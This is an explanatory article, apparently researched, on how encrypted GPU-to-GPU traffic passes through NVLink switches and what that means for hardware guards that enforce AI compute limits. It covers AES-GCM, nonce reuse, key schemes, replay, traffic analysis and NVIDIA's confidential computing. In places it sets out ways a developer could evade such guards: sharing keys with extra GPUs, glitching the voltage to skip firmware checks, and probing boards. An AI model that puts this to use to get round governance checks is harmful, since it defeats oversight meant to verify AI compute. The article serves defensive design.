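# Hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption through NVLink switches in governed accelerator racks

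## Accelerator racks, NVLink switches and guard processors

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units, or GPUs. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, the company's proprietary high-speed connection. Switch chips forward each message from one GPU to another. When the GPUs encrypt these messages, a switch can handle them in two ways. Under hop-by-hop encryption, each link has its own key, and the switch decrypts each message and re-encrypts it for the next link, so the data are readable (plaintext) inside the switch. Under end-to-end encryption, only the sending and receiving endpoints hold the key, and the switch forwards ciphertext that it cannot read.

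The difference between hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption matters for proposals to govern AI through its hardware. Some researchers want to fit accelerators with guard processors, small auditable chips that check or authorise what an accelerator does, partly by watching its traffic. Any such scheme has a trust boundary, which encloses the components that may handle plaintext. A switch that decrypts traffic must be inside this boundary and protected accordingly, while one that only forwards ciphertext can perhaps stay outside. NVIDIA has published little about its NVLink encryption protocol, so some of what outsiders can say about its switches is inference.

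### Why one model needs many GPUs

A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 288 GB, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, before any working data. Developers also need the computing capacity of many GPUs to train a network in a reasonable time, according to NVIDIA's (2025) guide to Fabric Manager, the software that configures NVLink switches.

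Every way of splitting the work among GPUs creates traffic between them. Developers can cut a large matrix into pieces and give one piece to each GPU. At each layer split this way, every GPU computes part of the result, and the GPUs have to combine the parts before the next layer can use them. In training, developers also run several copies of the model on different examples. Each copy produces its own gradient, a long list of proposed adjustments to the parameters, and the copies stay identical only if they all apply the same total. They get this total from an all-reduce, an operation that sums data from all the accelerators and gives each of them the result.

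Mixture-of-experts models add a less regular communication pattern. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so tokens must move between GPUs. NVIDIA gives this as the reason the model DeepSeek-R1 depends on communication from every GPU to every other. A GPU does no useful work while it waits for data, so encryption or a guard that slowed the links would waste computing time.

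### The NVL72 rack

NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025) describes the Blackwell generation of the rack as having 18 compute trays, each with four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs, and nine switch trays. A passive backplane, made up of wiring and connectors that do no processing, joins the trays. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* confirms that the 72 GPUs form one NVLink domain, the set of GPUs that can reach each other over NVLink.

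A message from one GPU to another crosses two links and exactly one switch chip. According to NVIDIA, each of the rack's nine switch trays has two NVSwitch chips with 72 NVLink ports apiece, which makes 18 chips and 1,296 ports. The rack's 72 Blackwell GPUs have 18 links each, which also makes 1,296. NVIDIA says that the trays connect all of these GPU links, so no port remains for a cable between two switch chips.

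The counts also strongly suggest that each GPU has one link to each switch chip, since under any other wiring some pair of GPUs could not use all of their links to reach each other. If the GPUs spread their traffic evenly, each chip carries an eighteenth of it. Messages between GPUs cross a single switch chip in this rack, but not necessarily in other NVLink systems. NVIDIA states that fifth-generation NVLink can connect up to 576 GPUs in a domain, and chips with 72 ports could join that many only if some messages passed through several switches.

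Each NVLink link carries 100 GB/s, counting both directions, so a Blackwell GPU with 18 links has 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth. A rack of 72 GPUs has 129.6 TB/s, which NVIDIA rounds to 130. For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA first announced 3.6 TB/s per GPU and 260 TB/s per rack, but its current specification lists 3 TB/s and 216 TB/s. PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* described the reduction on 2 November 2026, and many older articles still give the higher figures.

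These links largely carry direct memory access, in which one GPU reads from or writes to the memory of another GPU in the domain. According to the *MNNVL* guide, a service on the compute trays sets up the shared memory and sends the mapping information over ordinary Ethernet, while the reads and writes go over NVLink. The switch trays run their own operating system. One of its programs discovers the layout of the links, assigns an identifier to each port and writes the forwarding tables. Administrators can manage the tray through a command line or a web interface. An NVLink switch is thus a configurable computer with firmware, and whoever administers the rack can access its settings.

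NVLink stops at the edge of the domain. Data for other racks leaves through network interface cards, which connect to the data centre's Ethernet or InfiniBand network. NVIDIA's *Node Configurations* lists 72 ConnectX-8 cards, one for each GPU, in a GB300 NVL72, a later Blackwell rack. Another 18 BlueField-3 cards handle storage and management. In the GB200 version, the BlueField cards also connect to an external network. NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* notes that this network may reach remote storage and the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the same division for Rubin, with NVLink 6 inside the rack and ConnectX-9 cards between racks.

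| Bandwidth, both directions | Blackwell NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink per GPU | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| NVLink per rack | 130 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Network cards per GPU | 0.2 TB/s (GB300) | 0.45 TB/s |
| Network cards per rack | 14.4 TB/s (GB300) | 32.4 TB/s |

The GB300 network figures follow from one 800 Gb/s card per GPU. In both generations, a GPU can move several times as much data inside the rack as out of it, and a guard in a network card would see none of the traffic within the rack.

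### The flexHEG proposal

The guard processors come from a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which David Dalrymple conceived and the British research funder ARIA commissioned others to work out. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that states might accept limits on their AI development if they could check that their rivals kept to theirs, but inspection would expose the inspected side's models and methods. There is also no inspector that all the major powers trust. A device beside the chip could instead have access to the details of the work and release only a signed conclusion, for example that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computation.

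Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe hardware for this in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The guard processor, which they call a Guarantee Processor, collects measurements from the accelerator and checks them against rules. Its design would be open so that every party could look for backdoors. A secure enclosure, a casing that reveals tampering or responds to it, surrounds the guard and the accelerator. It could be as small as a chip package or as large as a rack. Larger enclosures are easier to design, but a single breach exposes more GPUs, and a failed part is harder to replace.

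The strongest version of the design adds an interlock, a guard component that sits on the data path, so everything entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it. The accelerator can then remain a black box, because the guard does not need to rely on the accelerator's reports of its own activity. The drawback is that the interlock must be fast enough to keep up with the data path.

Many of the guarantees under discussion concern groups of chips. A limit on training compute applies to the total across every accelerator that worked on the model, and a limit on cluster size restricts how many accelerators can work together. Petrie and Aarne note that a single accelerator may seem to be doing only ordinary matrix multiplication, and that the flow of data between accelerators shows the larger computation. Other rules would require a valid licence for computations above a threshold, keep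 chips within an approved region, or let a model run only on named devices.

Some uses need only verification, which is evidence about what a chip has done. Others need enforcement, which means the guard can stop a chip from breaking a rule. Enforcement requires more of the enclosure, because a guarantee about future use holds only if tampering disables the chip before the attacker can free it from the guard. For verification, it is enough that tampering with many devices leaves traces an inspector would find.

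None of this is a finished product. The working flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power consumption. They estimate that accelerators with built-in guards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unguarded chips at the frontier, which is why they give so much attention to parts that can be added to existing machines. They also think nation-state attackers can probably break the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

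### Keys, tags and nonces

A symmetric cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It is fast enough for bulk data, but anyone who holds the key can forge messages as well as read them. Public-key cryptography gives each device a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message for the device or to check its signature, but only the device holds the private key. These operations are slow, so systems normally use them at the start of a session to share a symmetric key, then switch to the faster cipher.

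Petrie and Aarne propose this combination for forming a cluster. The operator first declares which devices will send data to which. Each guard processor reads the list and gets its intended recipients' public keys, either from a local table or from an outside authority that can refuse to provide them. It then generates a random session key for its own outgoing data, encrypts that key separately for each approved recipient, and sends out the encrypted copies. A GPU that is not on the list gets no key and cannot decrypt the traffic, so encryption could cap the size of a cluster.

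Each sender shares one key with all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many places. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker who breaks into one recipient can read what the sender transmits and forge messages in the sender's name. They suggest that senders occasionally sign a digest of past traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgeries after the fact.

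For the traffic itself they choose AES-GCM, a cipher mode that hides data and detects changes to it. AES is a function that scrambles a 16-byte block under a key *K*. GCM applies it to a running counter and not to the data, and then combines the output with the data through exclusive-or (⊕), a bitwise addition without carrying:

C(i) = P(i) ⊕ AES(K; N, i + 1)

Here P(i) is plaintext block *i*, C(i) is the matching ciphertext block, and *N* is a nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. The receiver computes the same AES output and applies it to the ciphertext to recover the data. Since that output does not depend on the data, hardware can compute it in advance, so encryption adds almost no delay.

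On its own this would hide data without protecting it from changes. An attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. GCM therefore attaches an authentication tag:

T = GHASH(H; A, C) ⊕ AES(K; N, 1)

The secret value *H* is the AES encryption of an all-zero block. GHASH treats the blocks of the message as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at *H*. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. *A* stands for associated data, which the tag authenticates but the cipher does not encrypt. This suits a network because a switch has to read a message's destination address to forward it.

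A repeated nonce breaks both protections. The AES outputs for the two messages are identical and cancel out, so C ⊕ C′ equals P ⊕ P′ and the attacker learns how the plaintexts differ. The two tags also combine into an equation in which *H* is the only unknown. The equation has few solutions, and an attacker who finds *H* can forge tags. Petrie and Aarne warn that one reuse could reveal the secret key; more exactly, it could reveal *H* but not *K*. Devices usually avoid the problem by counting nonces upwards and taking a new key after a restart. The count also lets a receiver reject an old message that someone has recorded and resent.

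Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100, a GPU two generations before Rubin, has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, and encrypting all of that traffic would take roughly 3% of the chip's computing power. This is an order-of-magnitude figure, and they would prefer dedicated circuits, but it suggests that the arithmetic is not the obstacle.

### Attestation

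Encryption protects a message on its way to a key holder but does not establish what the key holder is. Attestation partly does so, through a signed report of a device's identity, firmware and configuration. The manufacturer places a private key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key. At start-up, the device computes digests of the firmware it loads. When a verifier sends a random challenge, the device signs the digests together with the challenge, which prevents an old report from being reused. The verifier then compares the digests with a list of approved versions and releases a session key only if they match.

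NVIDIA lists attestation among the functions of the management controller on its switch trays, so attestation applies to switches as well as GPUs. But a valid attestation report does not show that the approved firmware is free of flaws, and it gives little assurance once someone has extracted the private key. Petrie and Aarne describe a physical attack that bypasses the firmware signature check. The attacker disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip verifies the signature, and an unprotected chip then accepts unauthorised code.

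### Two adversaries

Most of these techniques reach AI hardware through confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation to protect a workload from the operator of the machine. Typically, a company rents GPUs from a cloud provider and does not want the provider's staff to see its model. The company willingly turns the protection on, checks the attestation reports and guards its keys, because the secrets are its own.

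In a governed rack, the party under scrutiny may own the building, administer the switches and write the software on every GPU. Suppose that a rule limits a training run to 72 GPUs, and that software on the GPUs can read the session keys. Unlike a cloud customer, a developer who wants to exceed the limit has a reason to pass a key to a seventy-third GPU, and the encryption will work normally for the extra machine. The keys therefore have to be in hardware that the developer's software cannot read. Encryption can also work against the guard processor, because two GPUs that share a key hide their traffic from a guard between them as well as from a curious operator.

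Developers can also avoid confidential computing altogether. Petrie and Aarne point out that it makes a record of a workload harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running something else without it. Physical access adds to the problem. When they wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA did not claim that its confidential computing withstood sophisticated physical tampering, and had only suggested that Blackwell might encrypt NVLink. An enclosure that shows signs of entry may deter an operator who wants to cheat in secret, but only an enclosure that disables the chip is useful against an operator who no longer minds being caught.

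How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. Petrie and Aarne think that software running on confidential computing may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. They would accept it between states as a stopgap, backed by inspections and other sensors. The party being checked also fears espionage, since a guard that reads all its traffic would be well suited to spying. This is a large part of why the flexHEG design has to be open to audit.

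A cloud customer controls the software on the two GPUs but not the switch between them, so end-to-end encryption addresses almost all of the risk from the switch. In a governed rack, however, the same party may control the switch and the GPUs on both sides of it.

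## How encrypted traffic passes through a switch

Suppose GPU A in an NVL72 rack writes part of a gradient into the memory of GPU B. It sends a packet with a payload, which is the data, and a header that gives the destination, sender and kind of operation. The packet in this example is a generic one protected with AES-GCM, not NVIDIA's own format. The notation GCM(K, N; A; P) means that a device uses the key K and the nonce N to encrypt the payload P and to compute a tag over the resulting ciphertext and the readable header A.

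### Hop by hop

GPU A shares a key K₁ with the switch, and the switch shares a different key K₂ with GPU B. The same data cross the two cables in different encrypted forms:

GPU A → switch: GCM(K₁, N₁; header; data)

switch → GPU B: GCM(K₂, N₂; header; data)

GPU A encrypts the payload, attaches the tag and sends the packet. Anyone who taps the cable sees ciphertext. The switch recomputes the tag with K₁ and discards the packet if the tags differ. If they match, it decrypts the payload and holds the plaintext in its buffers. It then looks up the destination in its forwarding table and moves the packet to the port for GPU B. There it encrypts the payload under K₂ with a new nonce and computes a new tag. GPU B checks the new tag and decrypts the payload.

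GPU B's check covers only the second cable. A compromised switch could alter the data before encrypting it again, or forge a packet that names GPU A as the sender, and the tag would still be correct. The tag would also be correct if a memory fault in the switch corrupted the plaintext before it was encrypted again.

This design also requires the switch to do a lot of computation. With 72 ports at 50 GB/s in each direction, a switch chip in the Blackwell rack would have to decrypt 3.6 TB/s at full load and encrypt the same amount. Timing is also a problem, because fast switches often start forwarding a packet before the end of it has arrived, and the tag usually comes at the end. A switch that re-encrypted this early would have to invalidate its outgoing tag whenever the incoming one was wrong, or a forged packet would leave the switch with a valid tag.

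### End to end

Here GPU A and GPU B share a key K, and the switch has no key at all. One encrypted packet crosses both cables unchanged:

GPU A → switch → GPU B: GCM(K, N; header; data)

The switch reads the header, looks up the port and forwards the packet. It cannot decrypt the payload or check the tag. Only GPU B checks the tag, and if it is correct, nobody without K has changed the packet since GPU A sent it. Replies work the same way in reverse, so when GPU A reads from GPU B's memory, GPU B encrypts the data and GPU A checks the tag.

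One disadvantage is that a forged packet reaches GPU B before any device rejects it, and the failed check does not show where the problem arose. Ordinary checksums help locate accidental errors. In UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, every 640-byte block has a 32-bit checksum (Kalyanasundharam, 2025, *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification*). A switch can verify this checksum without a key, but an attacker can also compute a new one without a key to match altered data.

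### What the switch has to read

Under end-to-end encryption, the destination travels as associated data, so the switch can read it and the tag still protects it.

If an attacker changes the destination in a packet's header from GPU B to GPU C, GPU C computes the tag over the altered header and gets a mismatch, whichever keys it holds. A compromised switch could instead leave the packet unchanged and send it to GPU C through the wrong port. If GPU A uses one key for all its receivers, GPU C can then decrypt the packet and will find the tag correct, so it also has to compare the destination in the header with its own identifier. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UEC 1.0 spec*, a standard for networks that connect AI servers, describes this check. Once the tag has passed, the receiver can rely on the routing information and verify that the packet was meant for it.

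The switch needs to read little more than which GPU a packet is for. It doesn't need the memory address. Kalyanasundharam gives UALink's routing identifier as 10 bits, enough for 1,024 accelerators. The receiver also needs some readable fields to find the right key and nonce before it can decrypt anything. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium recommends exposing only a short security header beyond the ordinary network headers. This header identifies the group of devices that share a key, the packet's counter value, and optionally the sender.

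An end-to-end tag cannot cover a field that the switch must change, since any change would make the tag invalid. Networks commonly let switches mark packets to report congestion. Ultra Ethernet also lets an overloaded switch cut off the payload and forward only the front of the packet as a warning. The tag is lost with the payload, so the receiver cannot tell a genuine warning from a forgery. To limit the damage, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium allows a trimmed packet to affect sending rates and retransmission, but forbids it from opening a connection or changing where data go in memory. A hostile switch can still use forged warnings to slow traffic, though it could do that anyway by dropping packets.

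Hop-by-hop encryption does not have this problem because each switch makes a new tag and can therefore change any part of the packet. Designers could also encrypt the header on the cables.

### Counting keys

In the Blackwell rack, hop-by-hop encryption with one key per GPU link requires 1,296 keys. End-to-end encryption with one key per pair of GPUs requires 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556. If each GPU instead encrypts everything it sends with one key that all its receivers share, 72 keys are enough. The whole rack could also use one group key.

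| | Keys in the rack | Stored in each GPU | Stored in each switch chip | One stolen key exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per link | 1,296 | 18 | 72 | one GPU's traffic over one link, with all its partners |
| One per pair | 2,556 | 71 | 0 | traffic between two GPUs |
| One per sender | 72 | 72 | 0 | everything one GPU sends |
| One for the group | 1 | 1 | 0 | all traffic in the rack |

These figures assume that one key serves both directions. With a separate key for each direction, the rack would have 2,592 link keys or 5,112 pair keys.

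How much traffic an attacker can forge with a stolen key also depends on the scheme. With a link key, an attacker on that link can pose to the switch as the GPU, or to the GPU as any of its 71 partners. With a pair key, an attacker can forge traffic only between the two GPUs that share it. With a sender key, an attacker can forge traffic to every receiver, a weakness that Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in their own scheme.

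The ranking changes if a thief extracts all the keys from one device. Under link keys, a thief who does this to a switch chip can read an eighteenth of the rack's traffic, if the GPUs spread their traffic evenly. Under pair keys, a thief who does it to a GPU can read only that GPU's traffic. Sender keys require the fewest keys of any scheme except a single group key, but each GPU stores all 72 of them if every GPU sends to every other. A thief who breaks into one GPU and can also record traffic at the switches could then read all the traffic in the rack.

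A GPU in the NVL72 would need 71 keys to have a separate one for each partner. At 256 bits each, these take up only about 2.3 kilobytes, so NVIDIA would not have to choose a scheme with fewer keys to save storage. Managing the keys gets harder as the domain grows, because 576 GPUs form 165,600 pairs, and as the number of ports increases. If each of a GPU's 18 ports had its own key for each partner, the GPU would need 71 × 18 = 1,278 keys, each with a counter, and the hardware would have to find the right key for every packet. The 18 ports could instead share one key per pair, but then no two ports could ever use the same nonce with that key. Including the port number in the nonce would be enough to prevent this.

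Designers of larger networks do treat the number of keys as a problem. The IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft internet standard, warns that a separate stored key for every secure connection can strain a device's memory, and proposes that devices derive keys when they need them. Ultra Ethernet already works this way in what the Ultra Ethernet Consortium calls cluster mode:

sender's key = KDF(group key; epoch, rekey number, sender's identifier)

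KDF is a key derivation function, which turns one secret into many keys that look unrelated. The epoch is a number that a central manager raises when, for example, a device has restarted and lost count of its nonces. Each device stores only the group key and computes a sender's key from information in the packet. This saves storage but does not isolate members from one another, because anyone with the group key can derive every sender's key. The consortium also defines a client-server mode in which each client gets only its own derived key and only the server can compute all of them.

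Derivation is also useful for replacing keys, since each key is safe for only a limited number of packets. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium puts the limit for AES-GCM between about 134 million and 24 billion packets, depending on assumptions about the attacker. A network card that sends 4,096-byte packets at 800 Gb/s would reach the lower limit in 5.5 seconds and the upper one in 17 minutes. In cluster mode, the devices can take the rekey number from the packet counter, so sender and receiver move to a new key at the same packet without exchanging messages.

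### Replayed packets

A recorded packet's tag stays valid, so without counters an attacker could resend an old write from GPU A and overwrite newer data in GPU B's memory.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a strict form of replay protection for NVIDIA's confidential computing. Both ends of a channel count messages, and each uses its count to determine the nonce. The receiver ignores any nonce sent with the message. If someone resends a recorded message, the receiver's count has already advanced, so the tag it computes doesn't match and the message fails the check.

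This method works only if messages arrive in order. Packets that reach a GPU through 18 different switches can arrive out of order, so an NVLink design of this kind would probably need a separate counter for each path. Each GPU would then need 18 incoming counters under hop-by-hop encryption and 1,278 under end-to-end encryption with pair keys. Alternatively, each packet can carry its number, and the receiver can record which recent numbers it has already accepted.

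Each Ultra Ethernet packet carries its number because the network may deliver packets out of order. The encryption layer ensures that no nonce repeats, while the delivery layer above it numbers the packets of each connection and rejects duplicates. Because connections can be very short, an attacker may try to replay the packet that opened one. To prevent this, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium allows the receiver to choose a random starting number for each new connection, which adds one round trip, or both sides to remember the lowest starting number still acceptable under the current key, which avoids the delay. A connection normally has to close after about 2.1 billion packets, before its packet numbers could repeat.

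One Ultra Ethernet delivery mode has no built-in replay protection. It is for operations that a device can repeat without changing the result, such as writing the same value twice. But if GPU A has since written a newer value, a replayed write restores the old one. The consortium suggests that applications add their own protection or that operators turn the mode off.

Under hop-by-hop encryption, counters stop someone on the cable from replaying packets, but a compromised switch can save the plaintext and encrypt it again later with a current nonce, and GPU B would accept it. Under end-to-end encryption, the switch can replay a packet only by resending the old ciphertext, which GPU B rejects. In both designs, the switch can still delay or drop packets, and GPU B may not notice a missing packet until a later one arrives.

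### What remains visible

Under end-to-end encryption, the switch can still detect which GPUs exchange packets, how large the packets are and when they pass. AES-GCM ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so it does not hide size. The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification Webinar* (2025) lists fixed block sizes among the features that keep its switches simple. Fixed blocks also hide some detail about individual messages, but an observer can still count the blocks.

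An observer could probably learn a good deal from these traffic patterns. If all the GPUs exchange similar amounts of data in regular bursts, they are probably training a model, and the interval between bursts gives the length of a training step. The volume of gradients roughly indicates the number of parameters. Uneven traffic that changes from moment to moment would suggest a mixture-of-experts model. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium places such attacks outside its threat model, for both the encrypted data and the readable headers. Padding and dummy traffic would hide the patterns but use up the bandwidth that NVLink racks are built to provide.

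The information that can be read without keys would help an inspector as much as a spy. A guard without keys could use it to count how many GPUs are exchanging data, which is most of what is needed to enforce a limit on cluster size.

Hop-by-hop encryption can hide more than end-to-end encryption from someone who taps a cable. If the devices encrypt the header too, the eavesdropper knows which cable the packet is on but not where it will go next. The switch can still read the whole packet. Designers can also combine the methods by encrypting the payload end to end and then encrypting the whole packet on each link. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends this kind of layering for AI data centres, though it requires more encryption hardware.

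### The same choice in published standards

PCI Express, or PCIe, is the standard connection between a computer's processor and devices such as GPUs. Its encryption feature, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), supports both hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption. Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* explains that a link stream works only between two directly connected devices, while a selective stream crosses PCIe switches unmodified. One cable can carry both. If someone secretly inserts a switch between two devices that expect a direct connection, the link stream fails to start. According to the chip-design company Cadence, IDE uses AES-GCM to encrypt a packet's payload and authenticate the entire packet, so the header is readable but tampering with it can be detected. IDE can also encrypt part of the header, and the Linux kernel patch *[PATCH 04/11] PCI/IDE*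 defines a flag that a device uses to report support for this option.

One party can hold the keys while another configures the encryption. Williams, in *[PATCH v4 02/10] PCI/IDE*, notes that a trusted security manager can handle PCIe keys, but ordinary system software still has to set the registers. In a governed rack, the developer might control that software, so an inspector would want an attestation report that covers those settings.

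PCIe can support both hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption, and the same could be true of NVLink, so knowing that an NVLink connection is encrypted isn't enough to tell what its switches can read. NVIDIA clearly knows the end-to-end method, since Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU should let IDE traffic flow through for the two to use direct encrypted access. But PCIe is an industry standard, and NVIDIA was free to design its own interconnect differently.

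Ethernet networks usually use MACsec for hop-by-hop encryption and IPsec for end-to-end encryption. MACsec protects the link between neighbouring devices. In test examples published by the standards body IEEE, the authentication tag covers the Ethernet addresses and a security header, and the cipher encrypts everything after them, including the packet's IP address, which the next switch can read after decryption. IPsec works between more distant endpoints, and NVIDIA's *East-west Overlay Encryption* describes its two modes. Transport mode encrypts the payload but leaves the IP address readable so that nodes along the way can route the packet. Tunnel mode also encrypts the original address and adds a new header for routing between two gateways, so an observer between them can see which gateways are communicating but not which machines behind them.

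IPsec needs a stored session for each connection, which the Ultra Ethernet Consortium cites as a reason it is hard to use with very many endpoints. A single NVL72 has too few endpoints for this to matter much. Judging by the comparison with Ethernet, NVLink's designers can therefore use link encryption if the switch is inside the trust boundary and end-to-end encryption if it is not.

UALink is the closest published counterpart to NVLink. It also gives accelerators direct access to each other's memory. Kalyanasundharam, who co-chairs the consortium's technical task force, describes a layout in which each accelerator spreads its traffic evenly over several switches, with one port on each. According to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*, the designers first left security to higher layers, then added it to UALink from draft version 0.7. Kalyanasundharam describes version 1.0 as providing end-to-end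 encryption and authentication for requests, read responses and write responses, with the switch outside the protected endpoints. This is meant to protect a tenant's data from people with physical access, the infrastructure operator and other tenants.

UALink's security feature includes encryption but leaves integrity and replay protection optional. With encryption alone, a compromised switch could not read a gradient but could flip bits in it, and the receiver would have no tag to reveal the change. A system described as "end-to-end encrypted" may therefore be unable to detect tampering.

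The consortium released version 2.0 in April 2026, according to Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026). Shukla (2026), in *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up*, explains that a switch forwards ordinary data untouched but decrypts and re-encrypts traffic on which it performs arithmetic. A tenant has to trust the switch with that traffic, and the specification defines how to authenticate the switch. Each tenant's group of accelerators has its own keys. Shukla describes the encryption in version 1.0 as "link level", which conflicts with Kalyanasundharam's account. Kalyanasundharam's account is more convincing because Kalyanasundharam helped to lead the technical work and states the end-to-end design explicitly, but the disagreement suggests that vendors use these terms loosely.

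Ultra Ethernet's optional security layer encrypts traffic between endpoints using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, and it explicitly treats the switches as untrusted. The standard doesn't cover authenticating endpoints or distributing keys, so a system built on it needs another way to decide which devices should receive keys. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (July 2026) clarify how devices obtain the mask that disguises the nonce when they use a stored group key directly. Ultra Ethernet shows that encryption through untrusted switches is compatible with fast AI networks, but its packets are relatively large. NVLink carries memory reads and writes in smaller packets, so a 16-byte authentication tag would take up a larger share of its bandwidth.

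UALink and Ultra Ethernet make end-to-end encryption of forwarded NVLink traffic plausible, and probably practical, but they are not evidence that NVIDIA uses it. Kalyanasundharam lists AMD, Google and Microsoft among UALink's promoters, but not NVIDIA, and a specification that several companies must implement has to include details that NVIDIA can keep private. NVIDIA also had its own switches, software and customers to consider, and might have accepted a switch that handles plaintext if it could attest the switch's firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Blackwell encrypts the NVLink pathway between GPUs, but their description is consistent with a switch that holds either 72 keys or none.

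## What NVIDIA's systems encrypt, from Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA has built confidential computing into three generations of data-centre GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin), but its treatment of NVLink traffic has changed between them. Hopper systems leave traffic between GPUs in plaintext. Eight-GPU Blackwell systems encrypt it, and their switches probably cannot read it. NVIDIA claims protection across the whole rack for the Vera Rubin NVL72, but has not made clear in its public descriptions whether the switches decrypt the traffic they forward.

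### Confidential virtual machines

On Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA's confidential computing usually protects a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer that a cloud provider rents to a customer. An administrator of the physical machine (the host) can ordinarily read the memory of the virtual machine (the guest). In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts that memory and blocks the host from reading it. Intel's version of this feature is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

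The host can assign a physical GPU to one guest (passthrough). Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the guest then sets up a protected channel. The guest's driver and the GPU's firmware perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which gives both the same secret key without either sending it. Data usually pass between CPU and GPU through a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that anyone on the host can read but that holds only ciphertext. With a suitable CPU, a Blackwell GPU can instead encrypt the PCIe connection directly.

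The guest should check the GPU's attestation report before it sends any secrets. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) adds that the GPU accepts no work until a user in the guest marks it as ready. The keys last only as long as the driver's session. If the driver exits, someone has to reset the GPU before a new session can start.

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) explain the threat model behind these measures. They work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential machines. An attacker with access to the host may be able to read or change any data that leave a chip, so the chip has to encrypt and authenticate them first. A data-centre GPU's main memory sits in the same package as the processor, and its contents stay in plaintext. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external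 memory chips, does encrypt its memory traffic, according to NVIDIA's release notes for its R580 driver (2025).

NVLink traffic also leaves the package and passes through a switch chip. Under this threat model, NVIDIA must either keep plaintext away from the switch or include the switch in the trust boundary.

### Hopper's Protected PCIe mode

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode supports only one type of machine, an air-cooled server board with eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips. The host assigns all twelve devices to one confidential virtual machine. Traffic between CPU and GPU goes through encrypted bounce buffers, but NVIDIA states that communication between GPUs is not encrypted. NVLink therefore has no keys and neither hop-by-hop nor end-to-end encryption, so the data are readable both on the wiring and in the switches.

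The customer's guest virtual machine controls the switches. In Nertney's procedure, the host's administrator puts every GPU and switch into Protected PCIe mode before launching the virtual machine, and the customer then starts Fabric Manager inside it. In a user's log in the NVIDIA forum thread *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, the guest's driver finds four switch chips and tries but fails to initialise each of them. A reply asks which GPU generation the user has, because that determines whether Fabric Manager should run in the host or the guest.

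Since these switches handle plaintext, the customer needs evidence about them too. NVIDIA's announcement of the mode describes attestation that covers both the GPUs and the switches, and the R580 notes list a separate verification tool for it. An inspector would have to read the status reports carefully, because in Nertney's example, a system in Protected PCIe mode reports its confidential-computing state as "OFF" and shows the protection in a different field.

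The weak point is physical access. A reply in another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose NVLink data but lists practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find equipment that can decode it. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach a probe, and the probe might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. The reply describes the mode as an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

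These obstacles would protect a cloud customer better than they would protect a governance scheme. A developer trying to evade a guard could own the board, take its time modifying it, and ignore the errors that a probe causes. With state backing, the developer might also be able to build the decoding equipment.

### Blackwell's encrypted links

NVIDIA described encrypted NVLink for Blackwell before customers could use it. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper covers a mode that encrypts the NVLink pathway and assigns up to eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine. But according to release notes from the same month, R580 supported only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine, a limit NVIDIA expected to remove later.

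In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user finds that NVLink does not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. A reply says the feature will come in a later release, and a user then confirms that eight-GPU B200 systems work with the 590 driver and "full NVLink encryption". Nertney added Blackwell to the deployment guide in January 2026, and the April edition lists the B200 in both single-GPU and multi-GPU modes. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* also includes the newer B300, again with a maximum of eight GPUs.

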